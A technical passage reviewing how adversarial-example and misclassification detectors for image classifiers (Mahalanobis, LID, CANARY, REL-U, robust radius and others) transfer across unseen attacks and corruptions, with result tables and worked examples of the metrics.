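Mean accuracy is 88% when detectors are tested on the attack they were trained on and 78% when they are tested on a different one. Transfer also depends on direction. The detector trained on the fast attack scored 61% on DeepFool ℓ2, while the one trained on DeepFool ℓ2 scored 84% on the fast attack. The test used 500 images and their attacked versions, so each accuracy has a standard error of one to two points. This is much too small to explain the 23-point difference, although it could explain many of the smaller differences.

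Metzen and colleagues concluded that detectors generalise best to similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. They call an attack stronger if it fools the classifier and is harder to detect.

Their results on CIFAR-10 fit this rule less well. Detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly there, although DeepFool was again among the strongest attacks. This may be partly because the researchers attached the DeepFool detectors to a later layer than the others, so the detectors differed in more than the attack they were trained on. Transfer between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of the iterative attack was good on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it reached only 74% in one direction and 61% in the other.

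They also varied the strength of each attack. Detectors trained on weak perturbations usually worked on stronger versions of the same attack, but detectors trained on strong perturbations often failed on weaker versions. One exception shows why detectors also need to be tested on the attack they were trained on. On ImageNet, a detector trained on the weakest iterative ℓ2 attack did no better than chance on that attack. A detector trained at three times the strength detected the weak version with 78% accuracy, so the images did contain usable evidence and the first detector's training had failed.

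### The Mahalanobis and LID detectors

Many later studies compare their methods with two detectors from 2018. One, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), computes the average hidden features of each class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the features normally vary a lot. Before measuring this distance, the detector shifts the image slightly towards the nearest class. Logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images then combines the distances from different layers.

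The other detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image in feature space. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) estimate LID as −1 divided by the average of ln(rᵢ/r_k) over the k nearest neighbours, where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest. They find higher values for attacked images. Logistic regression combines the estimates from different layers. Its training data include noisy images labelled as clean, which makes it less likely to flag every perturbation.

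Both papers reported that a detector fitted to a simple attack could also detect more complex attacks. Cohen and colleagues tested this claim in 2019, along with a detector of their own. Their detector identifies the training images that most influenced a prediction and checks whether those images are also close to the new image in feature space, as they usually are when the new image is clean.

Each detector was trained on FGSM and tested on five other attacks. The table shows the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones when it uses only the classifier's last hidden layer. The "own" columns give its AUROC when it was trained on the same attack it was tested on.

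| Test attack | CIFAR-10: FGSM-trained | CIFAR-10: own | CIFAR-100: FGSM-trained | CIFAR-100: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| JSMA | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.600 | 0.621 |
| CW | 0.896 | 0.970 | 0.687 | 0.716 |
| PGD | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.694 | 0.725 |
| EAD | 0.689 | 0.853 | 0.593 | 0.617 |

On CIFAR-10, the FGSM-trained detector's AUROC fell from 0.968 on FGSM to 0.689 on EAD, but rose to 0.990 on JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. An unseen attack can therefore be easier to detect than the one used in training, and a detector's performance on a single test attack is a poor predictor of its performance on others.

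The "own" columns show how much of each fall is due to transfer and how much to the difficulty of the attack. On CIFAR-10, 0.115 of the 0.279 fall from FGSM to EAD remains when the detector trains on EAD, and the other 0.164 is due to training on a different attack. The fall on CIFAR-100 is similar, from 0.839 to 0.593, but only about 0.02 of it comes from transfer. The rest arises because EAD is hard for this detector to recognise on that dataset. *FeatureLens* (2025) tests transfer among four attacks but omits the same-attack results from its summary table, so that table alone does not allow this comparison.

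### A loss caused by one setting

The transfer loss on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the size of the nudge, which Cohen and colleagues tuned on validation data. With one layer, the Mahalanobis detector has one distance per image, and logistic regression on a single number can only keep the ranking or reverse it. Training on FGSM instead of EAD can still affect the AUROC by changing which nudge size is chosen.

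The selected sizes fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the best size was the same for FGSM and JSMA, and the two JSMA scores in the table are identical. The best size for DeepFool and PGD was four times smaller, and training on FGSM lowered the scores by about 0.015. For CW and EAD, the best size was 20 times smaller, and the scores fell by 0.074 and 0.164.

The LID results are similar. On CIFAR-100, ten neighbours worked best for all six attacks, and training on FGSM gave exactly the same AUROC on every attack as training on the attack itself. The transfer gap was therefore zero, but the AUROC on DeepFool and EAD was only 0.52.

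Using features from every layer gives the detectors more to learn. It raised their scores on FGSM but usually made transfer to other attacks worse. The table shows results for the influence-based detector on CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM each time.

| Features | AUROC on FGSM | Mean AUROC on the five unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| All layers | 1.000 | 0.817 |

A researcher who chose between these versions by FGSM score would pick the one that does much worse on the other attacks. Extra layers do not always hurt, though. On CIFAR-100 the mean fell only from 0.810 to 0.779, and the scores on JSMA and PGD improved.

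### How much of a lead comes from transfer

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, follow an image's features through a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to the features it receives. The detector records the size of each correction and its angle to a fixed direction, and a random forest uses these measurements to separate clean from attacked images.

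This transport detector was trained on the fast gradient attack (called FGM in the paper) and tested on seven other attacks. Its largest lead over the Mahalanobis detector was on CIFAR-10 with BIM, an iterative version of FGM, where its accuracy was 96.0% against 77.2%. On CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack, the two detectors were almost level, at 73.3% and 73.1%.

They also tested a detector that uses image statistics instead of the classifier's features. Each cell in the table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy after training on the test attack, followed by the accuracy after training on FGM.

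| Test attack | Transport | Mahalanobis | Image statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 97.5 → 96.0 | 86.8 → 77.2 | 95.0 → 93.9 |
| AutoAttack | 88.9 → 85.1 | 80.5 → 72.1 | 88.8 → 51.8 |
| DeepFool | 100.0 → 91.0 | 91.5 → 80.1 | 99.8 → 51.4 |
| CW | 98.0 → 93.2 | 85.6 → 79.9 | 93.9 → 50.8 |
| Mean of all seven | 96.4 → 91.2 | 84.6 → 78.0 | 94.8 → 64.6 |

The transport detector outperforms Mahalanobis by an average of 13.3 points on unseen attacks. It leads by 11.8 points even when both detectors train on the test attack, so most of its advantage comes from being a better detector in general. Only about 1.4 points come from the fact that its performance drops less when the test attack differs from the training attack.

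The detector based on image statistics is the clearest case of failed transfer. It scored 93.9% on BIM without training on it, so tests on only close relatives of FGM would have suggested that it generalised well. On CW it fell to 50.8%, about chance, although it could detect CW with 93.9% accuracy after training on it.

Karkar and colleagues also changed the classifier's training so that its blocks move the features as little as possible. This raised the transport detector's accuracy on FGM from 97.1% to 98.7%, but it lowered the CW accuracy of the detector trained on FGM from 93.2% to 75.2%. They suggest that the change makes features from the training attack less varied, which harms generalisation. The comparison involves two different classifiers, so the attacked images differ as well.

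The paper counts failed attacks as attacks in its main results but reports successful ones separately. After training on FGM, the transport detector flagged 98.5% of the AutoAttack images that fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier. Its overall accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it flagged only about 78% of all AutoAttack images. Most of the attacks it missed therefore had not caused a new error, which is a fault in an attack detector but an advantage in a misclassification detector.

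### Accuracy and macro-F1 on attacked faces

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, started from CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. They added a small trainable network to its image branch and learned the wording of its text prompts as numerical vectors. They then trained a detector on each of eight attacks on photographs of faces and tested it on all eight. These are some of the results for the detector trained on FGSM:

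| Test attack | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.95 | 99.81 |
| PGD | 99.80 | 99.23 |
| TIFGSM | 98.39 | 94.44 |
| TIPIM | 94.47 | 84.39 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding attacked images and one for finding clean ones, so it gives both classes equal weight even if one has few images. On TIPIM, an attack designed to hide a person's identity from face recognition, macro-F1 is ten points lower than accuracy.

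The gap comes from class imbalance. The paper does not state the class proportions in these test sets, but the paired figures fit a set with about 7% clean images if nearly all the mistakes are missed attacks. This assumption is reasonable because the same detector made almost no mistakes of either kind on the FGSM set. With 20% clean images, as in the training data, the macro-F1 on TIPIM would have been about 92% instead of 84%.

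If the detector is tested on 1,000 images, 70 clean and 930 attacked, and its only mistakes are 55 missed attacks, its accuracy is 94.5%. It labels 125 images as clean, but only 70 of them are, so its precision on the clean class is 56% and its F1 on that class is 0.72. Its F1 on the attacked class is 0.97, and the average of the two F1 scores is 0.84.

A detector that flagged every image would have an accuracy of 93% and a macro-F1 of 48% on this set, so the FGSM-trained detector's 94.47% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. However, its macro-F1 of 84.39% overstates how badly it transfers to TIPIM. It catches about 94% of the TIPIM images and accepts almost all the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 97%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its macro-F1 would also be about 97%.

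The loss on TIPIM also depended on the attack's strength. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the maximum change per pixel raised from 5/255 to 10/255, the FGSM-trained detector's macro-F1 on TIPIM was 98.76%.

The high scores elsewhere in the matrix are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem, because most of the eight attacks are variants of FGSM. *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses a more demanding split. It trains on white-box attacks, which use the classifier's internals, and tests on black-box attacks, which do not, then swaps the two. It also trains a detector on several attacks and tests it on each of them, but does not call this a test on unseen attacks.

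### Between attacks and corruptions

*Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) included corruptions in its transfer matrix. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues ran each image through two classifiers with different architectures and trained an SVM on both sets of output probabilities. Two networks tend to make different mistakes on the same attacked image, so disagreement between them suggests an attack.

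Their label is closer than most to the failure label. They increased each perturbation until one of the classifiers, chosen at random, made a mistake, and counted only those images as positives. If the perturbation never caused a mistake, they used the clean image as a negative. But they also labelled misclassified clean images as negatives, and the set has no perturbed images that the chosen classifier got right. A detector can therefore score well just by recognising the perturbation, as in Gorbett and Blanchard's test on ImageNet-C.

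The table averages their CIFAR-10 accuracies over four attacks and three corruptions (Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise), excluding cases where the training and test perturbations were the same.

| Trained on | Other attacks (%) | Other corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attack | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| One corruption | 77.0 | 84.5 |

Detectors trained on an adversarial attack worked about equally well on corruptions and on other attacks. Detectors trained on a corruption did worse on both. The blur-trained detector scored 97% on blur and 67% on DeepFool, while the DeepFool-trained detector scored 91% on both.

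The corruptions had to change the pixels more than most of the attacks did to cause an error, so the corruption-trained detectors may have become specialised to larger disturbances. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector trained on FGSM scored 89% on DeepFool and the one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 72%, even though the two perturbations needed changes of nearly the same size (mean squared differences of 0.0019 for FGSM and 0.0021 for salt-and-pepper noise).

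## Detectors trained without any perturbed images

A detector trained on noisy images can learn to treat noise as a sign of error. Training it only on clean images avoids this and makes every corruption in the test an unseen type. Its transfer matrix then has a single row, with one score for each corruption.

In the earlier example, high-frequency energy (v) became a useful cue because the training images differed in noise. A detector trained only on clean images is much less likely to use v, but it still could. If a classifier often mislabels photographs of smooth, plain objects, the detector could learn to associate low v with errors and then flag every blurred image.

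Training only on clean images also has drawbacks. Errors on clean images are scarce, and they may have different causes from errors on corrupted images. A classifier can confuse two dog breeds in a sharp photograph because they look alike, or in a blurred one because the blur has erased the details that distinguish them. The designer also has no foggy images for checking whether fog shifts the detector's scores past its threshold.

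Because so few errors are available, several researchers have designed detectors that learn very little from them. Relative uncertainty fits one number for each pair of classes and CANARY fits a single weight, whereas ConfidNet fits a small network. Another score, the robust radius, uses errors only to tune one setting.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues tested how well scores trained only on clean images work on other images. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers ordinary test images, the 15 standard corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. The table below gives some of their results for a convolutional network, as AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better). The corruption columns average over all types and severities, so they don't show any difference between noise and blur.

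| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.6 | 93.0 | 70.2 | 289 |
| MSP with dropout | 5.2 | 81.4 | 67.0 | 269 |
| ConfidNet | 5.3 | 88.8 | 72.7 | 290 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 5.2 | 97.5 | 91.3 | 327 |

The dropout version of MSP averages the probabilities from 50 runs of the network, each with random units switched off. DeVries and Taylor's method trains the classifier to output its own confidence. It tied for the best result on clean CIFAR-10 but had the worst of the four on the corrupted images, so a good score on clean images is weak evidence of good performance under corruption.

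Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method they tested beat the simple softmax scores across a realistic range of failures. This conclusion covers the classifier and the score together, because AURC also rewards accuracy and dropout made the classifier more accurate. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout score on clean CIFAR images, so the case against using it with a frozen classifier is weaker than the overall conclusion suggests. ConfidNet's AURC was slightly better than plain MSP's on corrupted CIFAR-10 and about the same on corrupted CIFAR-100.

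They also found that 32-bit arithmetic can lower MSP's measured performance, because very high probabilities round to exactly 1 and MSP can no longer rank those predictions against each other. On a vision transformer trained for CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of predictions and lowered MSP's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. A new detector could appear to beat MSP by 0.09 for this reason alone. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers almost eliminates the problem.

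### Relative uncertainty

MSP ignores which classes compete with the predicted one. Yet some confusions are much more common than others, and most of the dogs that one CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong were labelled as cats. Dadalto and colleagues use this in a score they call relative uncertainty, or REL-U:

s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i, and dᵢⱼ measures how suspicious it is for classes i and j to share the probability. A direct formula gives these numbers, up to a common scale:

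dᵢⱼ = max(0, λ · average of pᵢpⱼ over errors − (1 − λ) · average of pᵢpⱼ over correct predictions)

The parameter λ sets the balance between the two averages, and dᵢᵢ is always zero.

Suppose the average product for cat and dog is 0.20 on errors and 0.04 on correct predictions. With λ = 0.5, d is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 for that pair. If the average for cat and fox is 0.03 in both groups, d is 0. Now take two images, both with a cat probability of 0.6. In the first, dog has the other 0.4, and the score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.038. In the second, fox has the other 0.4, and the score is 0. MSP gives the two predictions the same score. (The numbers are invented.)

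If every dᵢⱼ between different classes were 1, the score would be 1 − Σpᵢ². An earlier detector, Doctor, uses this formula and needs no training.

To test the score under corruption, Dadalto and colleagues learned the matrix from part of the clean CIFAR-10 test set. They then scored corrupted versions of the remaining images, using 19 corruption types at the highest severity, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. The table shows their AUROC values averaged by family, with matrices learned from half of the test set.

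| Family | ResNet-34: Doctor | ResNet-34: REL-U | DenseNet-121: Doctor | DenseNet-121: REL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weather | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Digital | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All 19 types | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

On corrupted images, REL-U's AUROC was higher than Doctor's by an average of 0.03 on one network and 0.015 on the other, although the two detectors had similar AUROCs on clean images. The largest gain on ResNet-34 was on fog, from 0.74 to 0.82. Information about which classes get confused therefore seems to carry over to some corruptions.

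It helped much less with noise. On ResNet-34, REL-U scored only 0.61 on Gaussian noise, against 0.75 on Gaussian blur. On DenseNet-121 the order was reversed, with 0.70 on Gaussian noise and 0.61 on Gaussian blur. Gaussian blur also reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy the most. The corruption that most reduced ResNet-34's accuracy was impulse noise, on which REL-U scored 0.67. A detector trained only on clean images can therefore be weakest on the corruption that causes the most classifier errors, and that corruption depends on the classifier.

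The matrix can be learned from few errors when there are few classes, because ten classes require only 45 separate values of dᵢⱼ. Learning it from 1,000 clean images, which contain about 46 of ResNet-34's errors, still gave an average AUROC of 0.78. A small neural network trained on hidden features is more flexible but did worse with the same kind of data. When Dadalto and colleagues tested both detectors on clean images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of correct predictions, REL-U missed 14.1% of ResNet-34's errors and the small network missed 33.6%.

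The corruption experiment has no MSP baseline, so it doesn't show whether REL-U beats the simplest alternative. Doctor is a reasonable substitute, since in Shin and Kim's tests its average AUROC was within about 0.003 of MSP's on three ImageNet classifiers. But in *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025), REL-U's AUROC on clean images was 0.03 to 0.09 lower than MSP's in all five combinations of dataset and network.

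A shortage of errors could explain part of this. Yan and Weng learned each matrix from a tenth of the test images. On ImageNet, that gave them roughly 1,200 errors to fit a matrix with 499,500 separate values. On CIFAR-10, their most accurate network made only about 25 errors in the images used for fitting. The method looks better suited to a classifier that has few classes and makes enough errors to learn from.

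### How CANARY works

CANARY, which combines MSP with a distance between hidden features, learns even less from errors. Shin and Kim build the score in four steps:

1. Collect the last-layer features of the training images that the classifier got right. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove those directions from every image's features. A vision transformer with 768 feature dimensions keeps the other 256.
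2. For a new image, measure the distance from its remaining features to those of the correctly classified training images in the predicted class. The score uses the distance to the 100th-nearest one.
3. Convert MSP and the distance into percentiles, using clean validation images that the classifier got right. An MSP percentile of 30% means that 30% of those images had an MSP as low or lower. A distance percentile of 2% means that only 2% had a greater distance.
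4. Combine the two percentiles, s_m for MSP and s_r for the distance:

S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

A low S marks the prediction as suspect. The weight w is tuned on clean validation images. It ranges from 0.95 on the classifiers where MSP works best to 0.70 on the one where MSP works worst.

Two images might both have an MSP percentile of 30%, while one has a distance percentile of 50% and the other 2%. At w = 0.95, the second image's unusual features lower its score as much as a drop in its MSP percentile from 30% to 25% would. At w = 0.70, they lower it as much as a drop from 30% to 8% would.

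The first step is meant to remove information that MSP already contains by removing the main directions, which mostly separate the classes. It made little difference to the combined score, whose AUROC changed by no more than 0.0021 across five classifiers as Shin and Kim varied the share of removed directions from 0% to 90%.

The images in ImageNet-C are corrupted copies of the validation images used to tune w. This overlap matters little here because a single weight can memorise almost nothing about the images, but it would be a serious data leak for a more flexible detector.

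### The size of CANARY's gains

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five ImageNet classifiers and 77 sets of shifted images, giving 385 test cells. It matched or beat MSP in 379 cells on AUROC and 382 on excess AURC. Where it fell short on AUROC, the gap was at most 0.0002.

These counts don't measure the size of the gains. They also mostly reflect synthetic corruptions, because ImageNet-C supplies 375 of the 385 cells. The other ten come from the hard photographs (ImageNet-A) and the artistic renditions (ImageNet-R). The counts exclude ObjectNet, which was a separate test. The table gives the gain in AUROC over MSP, with the classifiers ordered from best to worst MSP on clean images.

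| Classifier | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 0.0023 | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | 0.0062 | 0.0018 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 0.0051 | 0.0135 | 0.0146 | 0.0077 |
| Swin-B | 0.0068 | 0.0069 | 0.0065 | 0.0105 | 0.0113 | 0.0191 | 0.0146 |
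| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0045 | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0095 | 0.0156 | 0.0280 | 0.0174 |

Averaged over the five classifiers, CANARY's gain over MSP is about 0.004 on ImageNet-C, 0.008 on ObjectNet, 0.009 on ImageNet-A and 0.014 on ImageNet-R. The best ImageNet-C result is on EfficientNet-B4 under weather corruptions, where MSP correctly orders about 839 of every 1,000 pairs of an error and a correct prediction, and CANARY about 851. For ViT-B/16 under noise, CANARY correctly orders two more pairs than MSP out of 10,000. Shin and Kim regard a shortfall of 0.0002 as within the variation between random seeds, and by the same standard this gain is a tie.

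For an operator worried about noise or blur, adding CANARY to MSP is safe but brings only a small improvement. It adds less than two microseconds per image when a graphics card processes images in batches.

CANARY's gains are larger where MSP is weaker, a pattern that Shin and Kim call the headroom law. They compared two differently fine-tuned versions of ViT-B/16 to check that the architecture was not responsible. CANARY's average gain was 0.0008 on the version where MSP had a clean AUROC of 0.878, and 0.0042 on the version where MSP had 0.865. This supports the pattern, though different fine-tuning also changes the hidden features that CANARY uses.

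One of their design experiments shows the danger of testing only on synthetic corruptions. Measuring the distance to training images of all classes, instead of only the predicted class, helped on the synthetic corruptions. On ImageNet-A the gain shrank, and with ViT-B/16 it became a loss.

CANARY cannot catch errors where both signals look normal, such as when a corrupted image of a dog has features typical of a cat and the classifier confidently calls it a cat. An adversary might try to produce such images deliberately, but Shin and Kim leave adversarial attacks to future work.

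### Robust radius

Yan and Weng use an image's robust radius as a signal, which needs no reference images. The robust radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. A small radius means the image lies close to a decision boundary, so its prediction is more suspect. For one ResNet-18, the median radius was 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for errors.

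Finding the exact radius is impractical for a large network, so they estimate it. Their fast method computes the FGSM direction, using the predicted class in place of the true label. It then takes a tiny step in that direction and measures how quickly each logit changes. From those rates it calculates how far along that direction another class's logit would first exceed the predicted class's.

Suppose the classifier predicts "cat", with a logit 2.0 above dog and 3.0 above fox. If the lead over dog shrinks by 100 per unit of pixel change, dog would overtake cat at 2.0/100 = 0.02. If the lead over fox shrinks by 300 per unit, fox would overtake cat at 3.0/300 = 0.01. The estimated radius is the smaller distance, 0.01, which is set by fox even though dog has the higher logit. MSP does not account for how fast each lead shrinks, because it depends only on the current logits.

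The score uses an attack but is not trained on attacked images. Its only setting is a temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Yan and Weng also propose radius-aware training (RAT), which trains the classifier on slightly perturbed images to move the decision boundary away from images it classifies correctly and towards those it misclassifies. The resulting classifier makes different errors from the original.

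On clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training, the radius had an AUROC of 0.926, while MSP had 0.898 in the main comparison. Training with RAT raised these to 0.959 and 0.937, which narrowed the radius's lead from 0.028 to 0.022.

For the corruption test, Yan and Weng chose settings on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted versions of other images. Their method did better than the baselines on all 15 corruption types. They report this in a chart without numerical values, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. The full method also retrains the classifier, so some of the lead may come from the retraining rather than the radius.

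The advantage may be limited to small images. On clean ImageNet images, the radius had an AUROC of 0.847 after RAT, while MSP had 0.868 on the same classifier and 0.864 on a classifier with ordinary training.

### Has anything overtaken MSP since 2022?

The FD-Shifts conclusion still largely holds for scores that replace MSP. Shin and Kim compared 19 other scores on ImageNet classifiers. On the three classifiers they report in most detail, no score that replaces MSP had a higher average AUROC than MSP across the shifted images.

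Several of those scores also use only clean images, and some failed badly. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC for finding errors was 0.81 on ConvNeXt-B but 0.42 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than chance. Under noise, its AUROC on ViT-B/16 was 0.37. Correct predictions on ViT-B/16 tended to look more unusual than errors. Training a detector without corrupted images therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work on them.

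The evidence for adding a second signal to MSP has changed. CANARY improved the average AUROC on all five classifiers. An earlier combination called SIRC, which adds a measure of unusual features that doesn't depend on the predicted class, fell 0.039 below MSP in its worst cell.

Some scores beat MSP by more than CANARY does on particular classifiers. On CIFAR-100-C with a ResNet-18, fDBD, which uses distances to decision boundaries, raised the average AUROC from MSP's 0.792 to 0.801 and the noise score from 0.710 to 0.741, while CANARY reached 0.796 and 0.720. But fDBD fell up to 0.066 below MSP in the ImageNet tests. An operator with labelled images from several corruptions could check whether fDBD suits a given classifier, but CANARY is less risky without such images.

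### Varied training images as an alternative

A detector trained only on clean images cannot learn the signature of any one corruption, because its training set contains no corrupted images. Another approach is to vary the training images so much that no single signature is reliable. The method of Qu and colleagues, described earlier, does this by favouring updates that also improve performance on a second batch with a different distribution. In a test of that method, a new corruption would count as unseen only if neither kind of batch had contained it.

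In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) train small add-on modules for an existing classifier, using less than 1% as many parameters as the original network. They train the module for altered images on AugMix images. AugMix is a promising source of variety because it kept more than half of its benefit on dissimilar corruptions in tests by Mintun and colleagues. However, the module changes the classifier's predictions, so the classifier is no longer frozen.

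In the same study, misclassification detection for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 got steadily worse as the corruptions became more severe. The REL-U results are all at severity 5, the hardest setting, while the CANARY results average over all five severities, so the two sets of AUROC values are not comparable.

### When corruption changes the meaning of confidence

REL-U and CANARY both depend on the classifier's probabilities, and corrupting an image can change how those probabilities relate to correctness. Sui, Li and colleagues studied this in models that answer questions about images, in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They applied 19 corruption types at five severities to the images in 849 multiple-choice questions and tested 13 models.

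For each answer, they measured the gap between confidence and correctness:

C = |correct − highest probability|

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The following numbers are invented.

| Image | Answer | Highest probability | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | right | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Corruption 1 | right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corruption 2 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both corruptions increase C, but they cause opposite problems for a detector that uses MSP. Under corruption 1 it may flag a correct answer, while under corruption 2 it accepts an error with a higher MSP than the original correct answer. A more lenient threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

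Sui and colleagues found that, in real models, some answers stayed the same but lost support, and some wrong answers became overconfident. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable, so a classifier's accuracy on corrupted images does not show whether its confidence still predicts its errors well.

The study probably overstates how often this happens on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected questions whose answers changed under corruption in three small models. A rise in C also does not necessarily lower AUROC, since the ranking would stay the same if confidence fell equally on every answer.

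The ranking gets worse when confidence falls for correct answers and rises for errors. If one corruption mainly lowers confidence in correct answers and another mainly raises confidence in errors, no weight or threshold tuned on clean images will suit both. CANARY gives MSP the same weight under every corruption, so it can catch an overconfident error only if the image's features are also unusual for the predicted class.
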